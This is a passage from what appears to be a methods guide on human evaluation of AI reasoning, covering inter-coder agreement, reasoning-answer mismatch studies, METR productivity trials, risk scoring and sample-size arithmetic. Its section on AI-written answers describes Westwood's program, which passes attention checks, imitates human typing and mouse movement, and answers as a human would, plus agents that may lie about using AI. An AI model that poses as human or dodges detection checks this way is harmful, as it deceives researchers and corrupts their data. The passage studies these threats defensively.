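This kind of coding is inductive, meaning the codes come from the comments. Researchers can also start with a fixed list of codes, which makes studies easier to compare, but they can then miss anything the list leaves out.

A second coder labels some or all of the same passages without seeing the first coder's labels. Suppose someone wrote, "I had to add 15 and 30 myself." One coder might label this "checked the working" and the other "step unclear". The rest of the comment may show which label is right, or the researchers may need to clarify the labels' definitions. They can measure the coders' agreement with kappa, but should do this before the coders discuss their differences, since discussion will remove most of them.

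High agreement shows that two coders applied the codes in the same way, but coders with the same expectations may still overlook the same important theme. Some qualitative researchers regard themes as interpretations, so they avoid kappa and use a second reader to challenge the first. That is reasonable if the result is an interpretation, but if the researchers publish counts, readers need to know whether someone else would have counted the same things.

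Counting themes makes them easy to compare with scores, but it loses information. Suppose 6 of the 20 people mentioned the unused $55. More than 30% may have noticed it, because nobody asked the other 14 about it. Similarly, Fernandes and colleagues found that 10.4% of people with full traces described them as a burden, but others may have felt the same and written about something else.

A count also gives a passing remark the same weight as a comment from someone who rejected the answer because of the $55. Separate counts for "neat" and "did not check" would not show that the person who wrote "It was set out neatly, so I didn't check the sums" gave the neatness as the reason for not checking. A problem that only one person mentions will come last in a table of frequencies, even if it affects the whole study. If researchers want to know how common an experience is, they can use the themes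 to write a questionnaire and ask everyone.

### When a model's reasoning and answer do not match

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, combined thematic analysis with automatic scoring to study reasoning in six languages: English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. They wanted to know whether a model's reasoning supports the answer it gives. Their method had four steps:

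1. A model answers a multiple-choice question, mostly on history, politics or facts about the world, and writes out its reasoning.
2. A translation model puts the reasoning into English if necessary, and the researchers remove the final answer.
3. A reader picks the option that the remaining reasoning supports, or marks it "inconclusive".
4. If the reader's choice differs from the model's answer, the trace counts as inconsistent.

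Two experts first read about 100 traces from simpler, two-option questions and used thematic analysis to draw up a list of errors. Annotators then applied the full procedure to a sample of the main questions, with two people assigned to each batch, and produced 72 annotations.

| What the annotators judged | Same judgement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer the reasoning supports | 80% | 0.70 |
| Whether the trace has enough information | 79% | 0.53 |
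| Whether the reasoning is coherent | 69.7% | 0.39 |

The annotators agreed more about which answer the reasoning led to than about whether it was coherent. The difference looks larger in kappa than in the percentages, partly because the questions had different numbers of options. Based on the figures, chance alone would have produced about 33% agreement on answers, which had five options, and about 50% on coherence. Coherence was still clearly harder to judge. One reader may accept an unstated assumption that another wants the trace to state.

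Ovalle and colleagues report that they found four main kinds of mismatch between reasoning and answer when they coded the 72 cases, but it is not clear which four they mean. The table they refer to lists three: contradictions, claims without support, and traces that end with more than one answer. Their full list has eight kinds plus "other", and some of the eight overlap. For example, a trace that states two incompatible facts could count as either a "logical contradiction" or "conflicting facts", so two coders could notice the same problem and label it differently.

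The researchers then used an older model, Llama 4 Scout, to judge 66,615 traces from six models that are also now old. The results suggest that answer accuracy does not reflect a large difference between languages. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 87.0% in English and 78.4% in Korean, but its share of inconsistent traces rose from 2.2% to 9.8%. For five of the six models, inconsistent traces were at least twice as common in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, and for the sixth they were 1.9 times as common.

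These rates depend on a judge that often disagreed with people. Ovalle and colleagues tested it on 24 traces for which both annotators had chosen the same answer, which should have been the easier ones. The judge chose that answer for 15 of them (62.5%, κ = 0.53). The sample is too small to estimate the judge's error rate precisely, but a judge that disagrees with people this often could have produced many of the reported mismatches.

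Translation errors could also explain part of the difference between languages. The researchers had a native speaker check 30 translations from Spanish, and 2 contained errors. They describe no similar check for Korean, which had the highest rate of inconsistent traces for every model.

One of the study's published examples shows why it helps to read individual cases. The question is where the greatest population growth has taken place. In the trace, the model rejects option A (Africa has the lowest economic growth) and settles on option D (Africa has steady growth), but the judge recorded its conclusion as A. Under the study's rule, this would count as a mismatch between the model's reasoning and its answer, though the mistake seems to be the judge's.

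The judge also labelled the types of error, most often ambiguous facts (24%), unsupported claims (23%) and illogical leaps (18%). Ovalle and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble supporting their claims than avoiding contradictions. This may be true, but the judge was compared with human annotators only on answers, coherence and sufficiency of information, and not on how it labelled the errors.

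### Two trials with software developers

Two trials by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, show that self-reports can mislead but can also prevent a study from reaching a wrong conclusion. The trials measured how long programming tasks took, not how well a model reasoned.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the original trial. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models.

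The researchers calculated the effect of AI as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Across 246 tasks, the result was +0.19, meaning that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The simple ratio of the average times gives a 34% increase, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, according to the developers' forecasts. Adjusting for this reduced the increase to 19%, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%.

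Before the study, however, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%.

Like the developers' estimates of how much time AI had saved, the task times were self-reports rather than objective measurements. Developers recorded how long they had spent on each task, and screen recordings provided a partial check. To record a time, they only had to remember what they had just done, whereas estimating the time saved meant imagining the same task without AI. Random assignment provided the comparison that they could not make from memory.

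The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, which was easier than judging how AI would affect how long they took, and they got the latter wrong. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the recorded times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

Becker and colleagues then examined 21 factors that might explain the slowdown, using interviews, developers' notes, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence that five had contributed, evidence against six, and unclear evidence about the other ten.

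This part of the study combines developers' comments and task times well, because each could provide evidence against an explanation suggested by the other. Some developers said they had used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment. If that had caused the slowdown, the slowdown should have been larger for them than for the others, but it was similar. Developers also said that AI helped less where they already knew the project well, and the times supported this, with a larger slowdown on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn that the groups were too small for firm conclusions and that their interview questions may have influenced the answers.

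Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort. This could help explain why they thought they were faster, though the researchers did not find clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with newer AI tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both margins of error included zero. Someone reading only these results might conclude that AI had gone from slowing developers down to helping them a little.

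The surveys and interviews revealed a selection problem. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand when "AI can finish things in just 2 hours". Others did not want to take part if they had to give up AI for half of their work.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, while the other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. Doing all ten would take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 hours with it, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the eight shorter tasks to the trial, the times are 16 and 14.4 hours, and the saving appears to be 10%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the two tasks that benefit most from AI never entered the trial.

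Researchers sometimes set the two kinds of evidence side by side in a table called a joint display. One for the METR trials might look like this:

| Question | Numbers | What developers said | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI save time in early 2025? | Tasks took 19% longer (margin of error 2% to 39% longer) | They estimated that AI had saved 20% | Their overall impression of speed was wrong |
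| Did the experiment make people overuse AI? | The slowdown was similar with and without reported overuse | Some had used AI more than usual | Overuse probably does not explain the slowdown |
| Did AI save returning developers time in late 2025? | Tasks took 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) | Among all developers, 30–50% had withheld some tasks | The saving is probably too low |
| Did AI save new developers time in late 2025? | Tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) | As above | As above |
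| Were the later task times accurate? | Developers recorded hours for each task | Some did other work while an AI agent was running | Some of the times are hard to interpret |

METR concluded that its new data were an unreliable measure of AI's effect. It thinks the true saving was probably larger than estimated but cannot say by how much. Lower pay may also have contributed to the problem. Developers earned $50 an hour in the follow-up, down from $150 in the original trial.

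Self-report was therefore a poor measure of speed but a good way to detect a broken design. The developers could not observe how long a task would have taken under the other condition, but they knew which tasks they had kept out of the trial and why. The figure of 30% to 50% may not be exact, but even a rough figure is enough to show that the submitted tasks were not a fair sample.

The recorded times give some support for this. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a blogger writing as TFD reanalysed the follow-up data and estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were of the same kind, leaving them out would have lowered the overall result. The reanalysis cannot include the withheld tasks, which may have had the largest savings.

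One of several new designs METR considered would assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a different solution. Everyone had eight hours to make the same piece of code run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

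Participants in this design cannot choose their task, and none has to work without AI. As a result, the pilot only compares two models on one task and cannot measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

### Combining several sources into one score

A joint display leaves readers to weigh the evidence themselves, but people who have to compare many systems often want a single score. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measurement tree, which produces a single score and shows where it came from. The individual pieces of data are at the bottom of the tree, and each point above them summarises the points directly below it, using a rule the researchers choose, such as the average or the highest value.

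Greenberg and colleagues, most of whom work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used such trees in the pilot of the Contextual Robustness Index. It scores the risk that an AI system will be unreliable or unfit for its purpose, from 0 for the lowest risk to 10 for the highest. The pilot drew on questionnaires from 70 people who had used the systems and on expert annotations of 196 sessions. The score builds up as follows:

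1. A user answers a questionnaire item about a session, or an expert annotator labels a feature of it, such as out-of-date information. The researchers convert each response to a number from 0 to 10.
2. They combine all the responses to the same item.
3. They combine the items into one score for users and another for annotators.
4. They average those two scores for each kind of test. In field testing, people used the system for its intended purpose. In red teaming, they tried to make it fail. In model testing, an engineer ran scripted prompts, so there were only annotators' scores.
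5. They take the highest of the three test scores as the overall score.

For the second and third steps, the researchers used the median, or middle value, in field testing and the mean in the other tests.

Averages can hide disagreement. Suppose two users and two experts rate how serious the problems are in two traces about Betty's wallet:

| | Users | Users' mean | Experts | Experts' mean | Overall mean |
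|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 1 and 3 | 2 | 7 and 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Trace B | 4 and 6 | 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both traces score 5, but they need different responses. Both groups think trace B has moderate problems. Trace A may contain a serious error that users don't notice, which could make it more dangerous. Taking the higher of the two group means would distinguish them, giving 8 for trace A and 5 for trace B.

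The median can hide even more. If five users give scores of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, the median is 0, although two of the five had the worst possible experience. The mean is 4.

A meal-planning system in the pilot received conflicting scores. Its overall score was 6.30 because the researchers took the highest of its three test scores, which came from the annotators' view of the scripted tests. The system scored 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing, where users gave it only 2.03. Averaging the three test scores would have given an overall score of about 4.2.

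Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may have done badly with single scripted prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled what people ask when planning meals. Each calls for a different response. The score of 6.30 does not help to choose between them, but the tree does show where to investigate.

Taking the highest score is a cautious way to measure risk, because good results in one test cannot cancel out bad results in another. But the result can then depend on one small, unrepresentative test. The meal planner's high scores came from small samples, and margins of error were not calculated in the pilot. Greenberg and colleagues therefore advise against using these scores to rank systems.

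### What to do when the sources disagree

Researchers should first check whether the comments and scores measure the same thing. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI in early 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Both answers can be right. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even if the chart adds little to the project.

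The same check applies to evaluations of reasoning. Readers can be right that a trace is clear even when a step checker correctly marks it as wrong. People sometimes give conflicting answers because they understood the question differently, as Popp and colleagues' interviews about "honesty" showed.

Some differences remain after this check. METR asked about value in three ways, two of which should have produced roughly equivalent answers: how long it would have taken to do equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value people would have produced without it. The answers differed noticeably. Comparing answers this way can show that people find a question hard to answer, but agreement would not prove them right, since a person can overestimate consistently.

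The next step is to go back to individual cases, starting with those where the sources differ most or the answers are hardest to believe. METR reviewed the seven people who had said on at least two questions that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. It compared their answers with their comments and, where possible, their published work:

- For two people, it could see the work and was confident that they had overstated the gain.
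- For two others, their descriptions of what AI had done did not fit what METR knew of the tools.
- One person did seem to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity.
- For the last two, there was too little information to judge.

Seven extreme cases cannot show how much the other 342 people exaggerated, and METR acknowledges that researchers' own biases can affect this kind of review. Researchers can guard against this by having someone read the cases without knowing the scores and by including some ordinary cases. If they examine only the answers they doubt, they will find mistakes only there.

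If the conflict remains, researchers should report both results and say which one they rely on for each conclusion. In the original METR trial, the recorded times are better evidence of whether AI saved time, while the developers' comments are better evidence of how the work felt. Averaging the measured 19% increase in completion time and the developers' estimated 20% reduction would suggest that AI made almost no difference, which neither source supports.

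In the follow-up, METR published its estimates and margins of error together with the reasons for distrusting them. Readers could see that AI had probably begun to save developers time, and why they could not use the trial to determine how much.

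## Who should take part, and how many?

METR's follow-up trial gave unreliable results because developers withheld some of their tasks. Evaluations of reasoning also depend on which people and problems researchers include, and careful analysis cannot make up for a poor selection.

### Experts or lay readers

If readers can solve a problem themselves, such as the one about Betty's wallet, they don't need a trace to judge the answer. When they can't, they have to rely on the explanation, so their judgement shows how far it informs or persuades them. Palod and colleagues chose high school graduates for this reason, and expected people who hadn't studied the subjects to find every explanation equally hard to follow.

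Researchers need experts to establish whether difficult reasoning is correct, but experts' results don't show what ordinary users would notice. In the lecture slides *Human Evaluation*, Reiter warns against asking computer science students to evaluate a medical system. But people can have relevant knowledge without a formal qualification. Reiter describes a study in which online workers who knew basketball marked errors in computer-written reports about the sport. Three workers marked each report, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

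Lay readers can also do well if the questions suit them. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, recruited 420 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find and pay participants. Five people compared each pair of answers to a search query, for example by choosing the one that was easier to follow. The researchers did not ask about factual correctness, because judging it would have required comparing the answers with their sources in detail. When they checked a sample against experts' judgements, they found no sign that the task was too hard for most participants.

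### Choosing the problems

Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, so each participant judged four wrong answers. If a model were wrong only 2% of the time, a participant would have to judge about 200 answers to see four wrong ones.

The drawback is that false trust then looks more common than it would be with a strong model, even if people's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers were the same with both models. People might also check less carefully if they rarely met an error, which would change the acceptance rates. Researchers should report the rates for right and wrong answers separately, so that readers can estimate how common false trust would be with a more accurate model.

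Planted errors let researchers show every group the same mistake, but the results may not apply to other mistakes. Current models rarely get 15 + 30 wrong, so a study that plants false sums may test readers on an error they seldom meet. Errors that models make on their own are more realistic, but some will be much harder to spot than others. A study can use planted errors to compare displays and a smaller set of natural errors to check whether the result still holds.

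Researchers also have to decide whether everyone sees the same problems. Palod and colleagues gave all participants the same four problems and drew another four at random for each person. Differences in difficulty could not explain differences between groups on the shared problems, and the random ones made the results less dependent on a few hand-picked questions.

Random selection tends to produce straightforward cases, so Reiter suggests sorting the material into categories and drawing from each, or deliberately adding difficult cases. A simple average over such a set no longer shows how people would do in ordinary use, because difficult cases are overrepresented.

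### Order, payment and advance plans

The order of the questions about each problem may have affected the trust ratings in Park and colleagues' study, and randomising the order of the problems does not address this. Researchers can ask half of the participants about trust first and see whether their ratings differ from the others'.

Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to read carefully. Palod and colleagues offered their bonus because they worried that participants might otherwise accept or reject answers without reading the explanations. But the results then describe people who have something to gain from being right, and who also have a reason to get help from a chatbot.

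An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it can answer correctly, such as an instruction to choose the third option. Researchers often exclude participants who fail these checks, which can bias a comparison if the checks come after participants have seen their version of the trace. If a long trace bores more people than a short one, excluding the bored readers removes evidence against the long trace. It is safer to place the checks before participants see any version.

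To preregister a study, researchers publish their predictions, sample size, exclusion rules and planned analysis before they collect data. If they make ten independent comparisons and there are no real differences, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Preregistration shows readers which comparisons the researchers had planned. It also guards against removing too many unusual results and presenting an idea that came from the data as though the researchers had it beforehand, both of which are on Reiter's list of mistakes.

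### How many people?

Two hundred judgements from 25 people contain less information than 200 judgements from 200 people, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. A standard formula adjusts for this:

effective number of judgements = total judgements / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of judgements per person, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between judgements by the same person. Every judgement counts as a separate piece of evidence if *ρ* is 0, but a person's judgements after the first add no information if *ρ* is 1.

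With 25 people, eight judgements each and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, so 200 judgements count as about 118. For a difference between two such groups, when the percentages are near 50%, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 118) = 0.13, or 13 percentage points

| Assumed *ρ* | 200 judgements count as | Margin of error for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10 points |
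| 0.1 | 118 | 13 points |
| 0.3 | 65 | 17 points |

Researchers can estimate *ρ* from a pilot study, but its value depends on what they measure. A person who accepts almost every answer gives very similar responses, so *ρ* is high for acceptance. If half of the answers are wrong, that person is right about half the time, so *ρ* may be much lower for accuracy.

Recruiting more people usually helps more than asking each person for more judgements. If the correlation between judgements from the same person (*ρ*) is 0.1, 1,000 judgements from 25 people count as about 204 independent judgements, while 1,000 from 125 people count as about 588.

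Researchers can also work backwards from the smallest difference they want to detect. A study has 80% power if it would find a statistically significant result 80% of the time when a difference of that size exists. For a difference of 10 points, each condition needs this many effective judgements:

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² = 392

Multiplying by 1.7 and dividing by eight judgements per person gives about 83 people per condition. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many, or about 333.

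With only 25 people per condition, a study would detect a true 10-point difference about a third of the time. Any difference it detected would be exaggerated, because only measured differences above about 13 points would be statistically significant. Reiter notes that many evaluations of computer-written text have too few participants. These calculations are for between-subjects designs. Within-subjects designs usually need fewer people, since participants serve as their own comparison.

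### How many problems?

Using too few problems limits a study just as using too few people does. Suppose a new display raises the share of errors that readers find by 20 percentage points in half of all problems and makes no difference in the other half. Its average benefit is 10 points. If researchers choose four problems at random, all four will be of the same kind one time in eight. They would then measure a benefit of 20 points or none at all, even with thousands of participants. With 40 problems, the measured benefit would fall between about 7 and 13 points 95% of the time.

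A mixed-effects model takes both sources of variation into account. For judgements that are either right or wrong, it can take this form:

log-odds of a correct judgement = overall level + effect of the display + this person's ability + this problem's difficulty + this problem's extra response to the display

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The model estimates how much people and problems vary and uses this variation to calculate the margin of error for the display's effect. The last term allows for the display helping with some problems more than others. If researchers leave it out, the margin will be too narrow for conclusions about new problems.

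Four problems are too few to show how much problems vary in general, and a statistical model cannot correct for this. A study with only four should therefore limit its conclusions to those problems.

### Answers written by AI

These calculations are valid only if people gave the answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that researchers can no longer assume this. Westwood built a program that used o4-mini, now an old model, to complete online surveys by itself. The program gave each simulated person an age, income and education, and recorded their earlier answers. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

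The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also varied its accuracy with the person it was playing, naming 95.5% of state capitals correctly as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% as someone who had not finished high school.

This shows that such a program can complete a survey, but not how often people use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that a program would also need an account with a believable history to earn money on a well-run platform. They distinguish these programs from people who ask a chatbot for help, which is easier and needs different defences. One team member works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

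Estimates of how many online participants are programs conflict. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, researchers led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected AI agents in 11–16% of responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere, but the responses they flagged looked more like the work of older, simpler bots than of AI agents.

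According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys that AI agents completed in a test and flagged none of the 124 that people completed. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outsiders examine the detector. The test also shows little about whether the detector would catch agents designed to evade it.

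*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of online participants failed tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been careless people rather than AI agents, since people may make more mistakes when rushing through paid surveys at home than when sitting with a researcher.

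Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on study participants who use chatbots for help, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers and matched them with records of 712,930 completed studies. Although 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, they had used it in only 1% of the completed studies. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of those cases.

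This figure may be too low, because about three-quarters of the workers also regularly used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly.

Studies of particular tasks have found higher rates. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that, judging by their keystrokes, about 9% of 928 Prolific participants submitted text they could not have typed themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs such as repeated pasting and asked people whether they had used AI. They flagged 8% of about 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of about 50 on Mechanical Turk, but had no independent proof of who had used AI.

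Participants probably use AI more in evaluations of reasoning than in the average study. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and a participant who has to find an error in a physics trace can paste the trace into a chatbot.

Suppose readers find 60% of errors with one display and 70% with another, but 9% of each group use a chatbot that finds 95%. The measured rates become about 63% and 72%, so both displays look better and the difference between them shrinks. Simulations in the keystroke study suggest that undetected cheating at the level the study found could make effects 10% smaller and increase the necessary sample by up to 30%. In the earlier example, the sample could grow from 83 people per condition to about 108.

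These findings also raise the question of whether random clicking or chatbot use could explain the results of Park and colleagues' study, whose 800 readers came from Mechanical Turk. Random clicking wouldn't explain the differences between types of error, because it would have hidden them. But chatbots could have produced a similar pattern, because model judges also had trouble noticing omissions without detailed instructions.

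### Which defences work?

No single defence catches both chatbot users and autonomous programs:

| Defence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Westwood's program passed 99.8% | Catch careless people, not capable programs |
| Asking people not to use AI | Suspected users fell from 4 of 50 to 0 of 50 | The fall could be due to chance |
| Asking afterwards whether they used AI | Commercial AI agents admitted it in 61 of 63 surveys | None of 150 people on Prolific admitted it |
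| Recording typing and pasting | Flagged 8% on Prolific | Misses retyped answers and programs that imitate typing |
| Blocking copy and paste | At least 27.5% on Mechanical Turk still seemed to use AI | 29.4% gave useless answers |

Except for the first row, these results come from Xu and Malkin. In February 2026, they also had three AI agents that work through a web browser try to complete their survey. Claude completed it in 17 of 30 attempts when the survey included no request to avoid AI, and in none of 30 when it did. Perplexity's completions fell from 21 to 7, while Gemini refused every time. Adding a request takes little effort, so it is worth doing, but Westwood's program shows that an agent with different instructions may lie.

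Asking for ratings instead of comments is not enough to keep out AI-assisted answers. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's optional detector for AI-written text does not check. Researchers had also approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions. A few people made most of these submissions, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms track the quality of each worker's answers across studies.

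Limiting what people can earn also makes cheating less attractive. The Pew Research Center allows one account per person on its survey panel. Members take fewer than two surveys a month on average and earn about $11 for each, so someone using AI to answer them could make about $22 a month.

Strict screening can remove good participants too. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents* (2026) reports that matching respondents with voter records made the results less accurate, because it excluded genuine people.

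Researchers also differ in how they handle answers they suspect AI wrote. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online reported seeing some that AI had written. Of these 44, 57% had excluded such answers, while 14% had included at least some without special treatment. The clearest approach is to set a rule for handling suspicious answers in advance and report the results both with and without them. In a small study, researchers can avoid much of the problem by watching participants work in person.

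### Can simulated participants replace people?

If participants are going to use AI to answer, researchers might prefer to simulate participants with a model they control. Simulated participants are quick and cheap, and their average answers are sometimes close to people's, particularly on familiar survey questions. Researchers can use them to test a questionnaire for unclear instructions or broken pages before paying anyone.

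They are much less reliable as a source of results. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that "digital twins", models given information about particular people, estimated public opinion poorly. Errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), another part of the same Pew study, adds that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a different study, in which people's digital twins did not reproduce their individual views.

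Giving the model more detail about each person does not necessarily help. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a comparison with 996 people in the United States. Simulating individuals from their demographic details tripled the error compared with asking the model directly for the overall result. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Pew study's findings are similar.

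Consistent results can also be falsely reassuring. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves and compared 21 simulated datasets with three human samples. The simulated samples came to reproduce their own earlier results more closely than they matched the human samples.

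Simulating more participants with the same model also doesn't help much. If 1,000 simulated answers have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about two independent answers under the sample-size formula. Even this overstates their value, because the formula does not account for a bias that all the answers share.

Simulated comments may also be misleading. Xu and Malkin compared suspected AI-written answers with the rest. The suspected AI answers mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one in the other answers, but were more alike. Of the suspected AI answers, 11.1% asked for personal data to be deleted, compared with 29.6% of the others. In a thematic analysis, simulated comments could make rare concerns look common and hide common ones.

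Evaluations of reasoning often set out to learn what people overlook, but a model playing a reader may notice an error that a tired person would miss, or miss one that is obvious to a person. In the medical trial, the simulated patients did better than people and struggled with different cases.

### Can someone else repeat the study?

ReproHum is a project that repeats human evaluations from published research on language technology. In 2023, Anya Belz, Ehud Reiter and other members reported that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to repeat and had enough information available. They found flaws in all but one of the experiments they selected. They decided to standardise each experiment and run the new version twice, since repeating a flawed procedure exactly would have shown little.

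Reiter's slides draw on the project to list common faults in procedure. Participants may not understand the instructions, or a badly designed page may confuse them. Researchers may not notice that participants are clicking at random. The software may have errors, or the task may be too complex and subjective.

A repeat can also give a different result by chance, even when neither study has a fault. Under the earlier assumptions, with 25 people per condition, the measured difference between conditions could easily change by up to 18 points from one run to the next. Even with 83 people per condition, a true 10-point difference would be statistically significant in both runs only 64% of the time. Comparing the sizes of the two effects and their margins of error is therefore better than asking whether both were significant.

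So that others can repeat a study, researchers should publish the exact traces, instructions and questions, the rules for excluding people, the analysis code and, where privacy allows, every individual judgement. The individual judgements also help readers resolve mistakes in a paper, such as the conflicting participant numbers in Bhambri and colleagues' study. When participants talk to a live model, researchers should save the conversations too, because the company may change or withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the study.

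### A planning checklist

Mothilal and colleagues list questions for researchers who use models to reason. They call the list an "argument pad rather than a checklist" because each answer should state a position and give reasons for it. The first four questions below adapt their evaluation questions, and the others cover the choices discussed above.

1. If a benchmark score is part of the case for using the model, does the benchmark require the same kind of reasoning as the task? How do you know that the model has not memorised the answers?
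2. Should participants judge the final answer, the individual steps or the trace as a whole? How will you check that they considered the reasoning?
3. Will you compare their responses with known answers, collect their opinions, or do both? Why does that suit your question?
4. If most of the evidence is qualitative, why is that enough for the conclusion you want to draw?
5. Who will use the system, and do your participants resemble them? Can they check the answers without the trace?
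6. What share of the answers will be wrong, and did the errors occur naturally or did you plant them?
7. What is the smallest difference that would matter in practice? Do you have enough people and enough problems to detect it?
8. What will you do about answers that AI may have written, and did you decide before seeing the results?
9. Could another team run the study from what you plan to publish?
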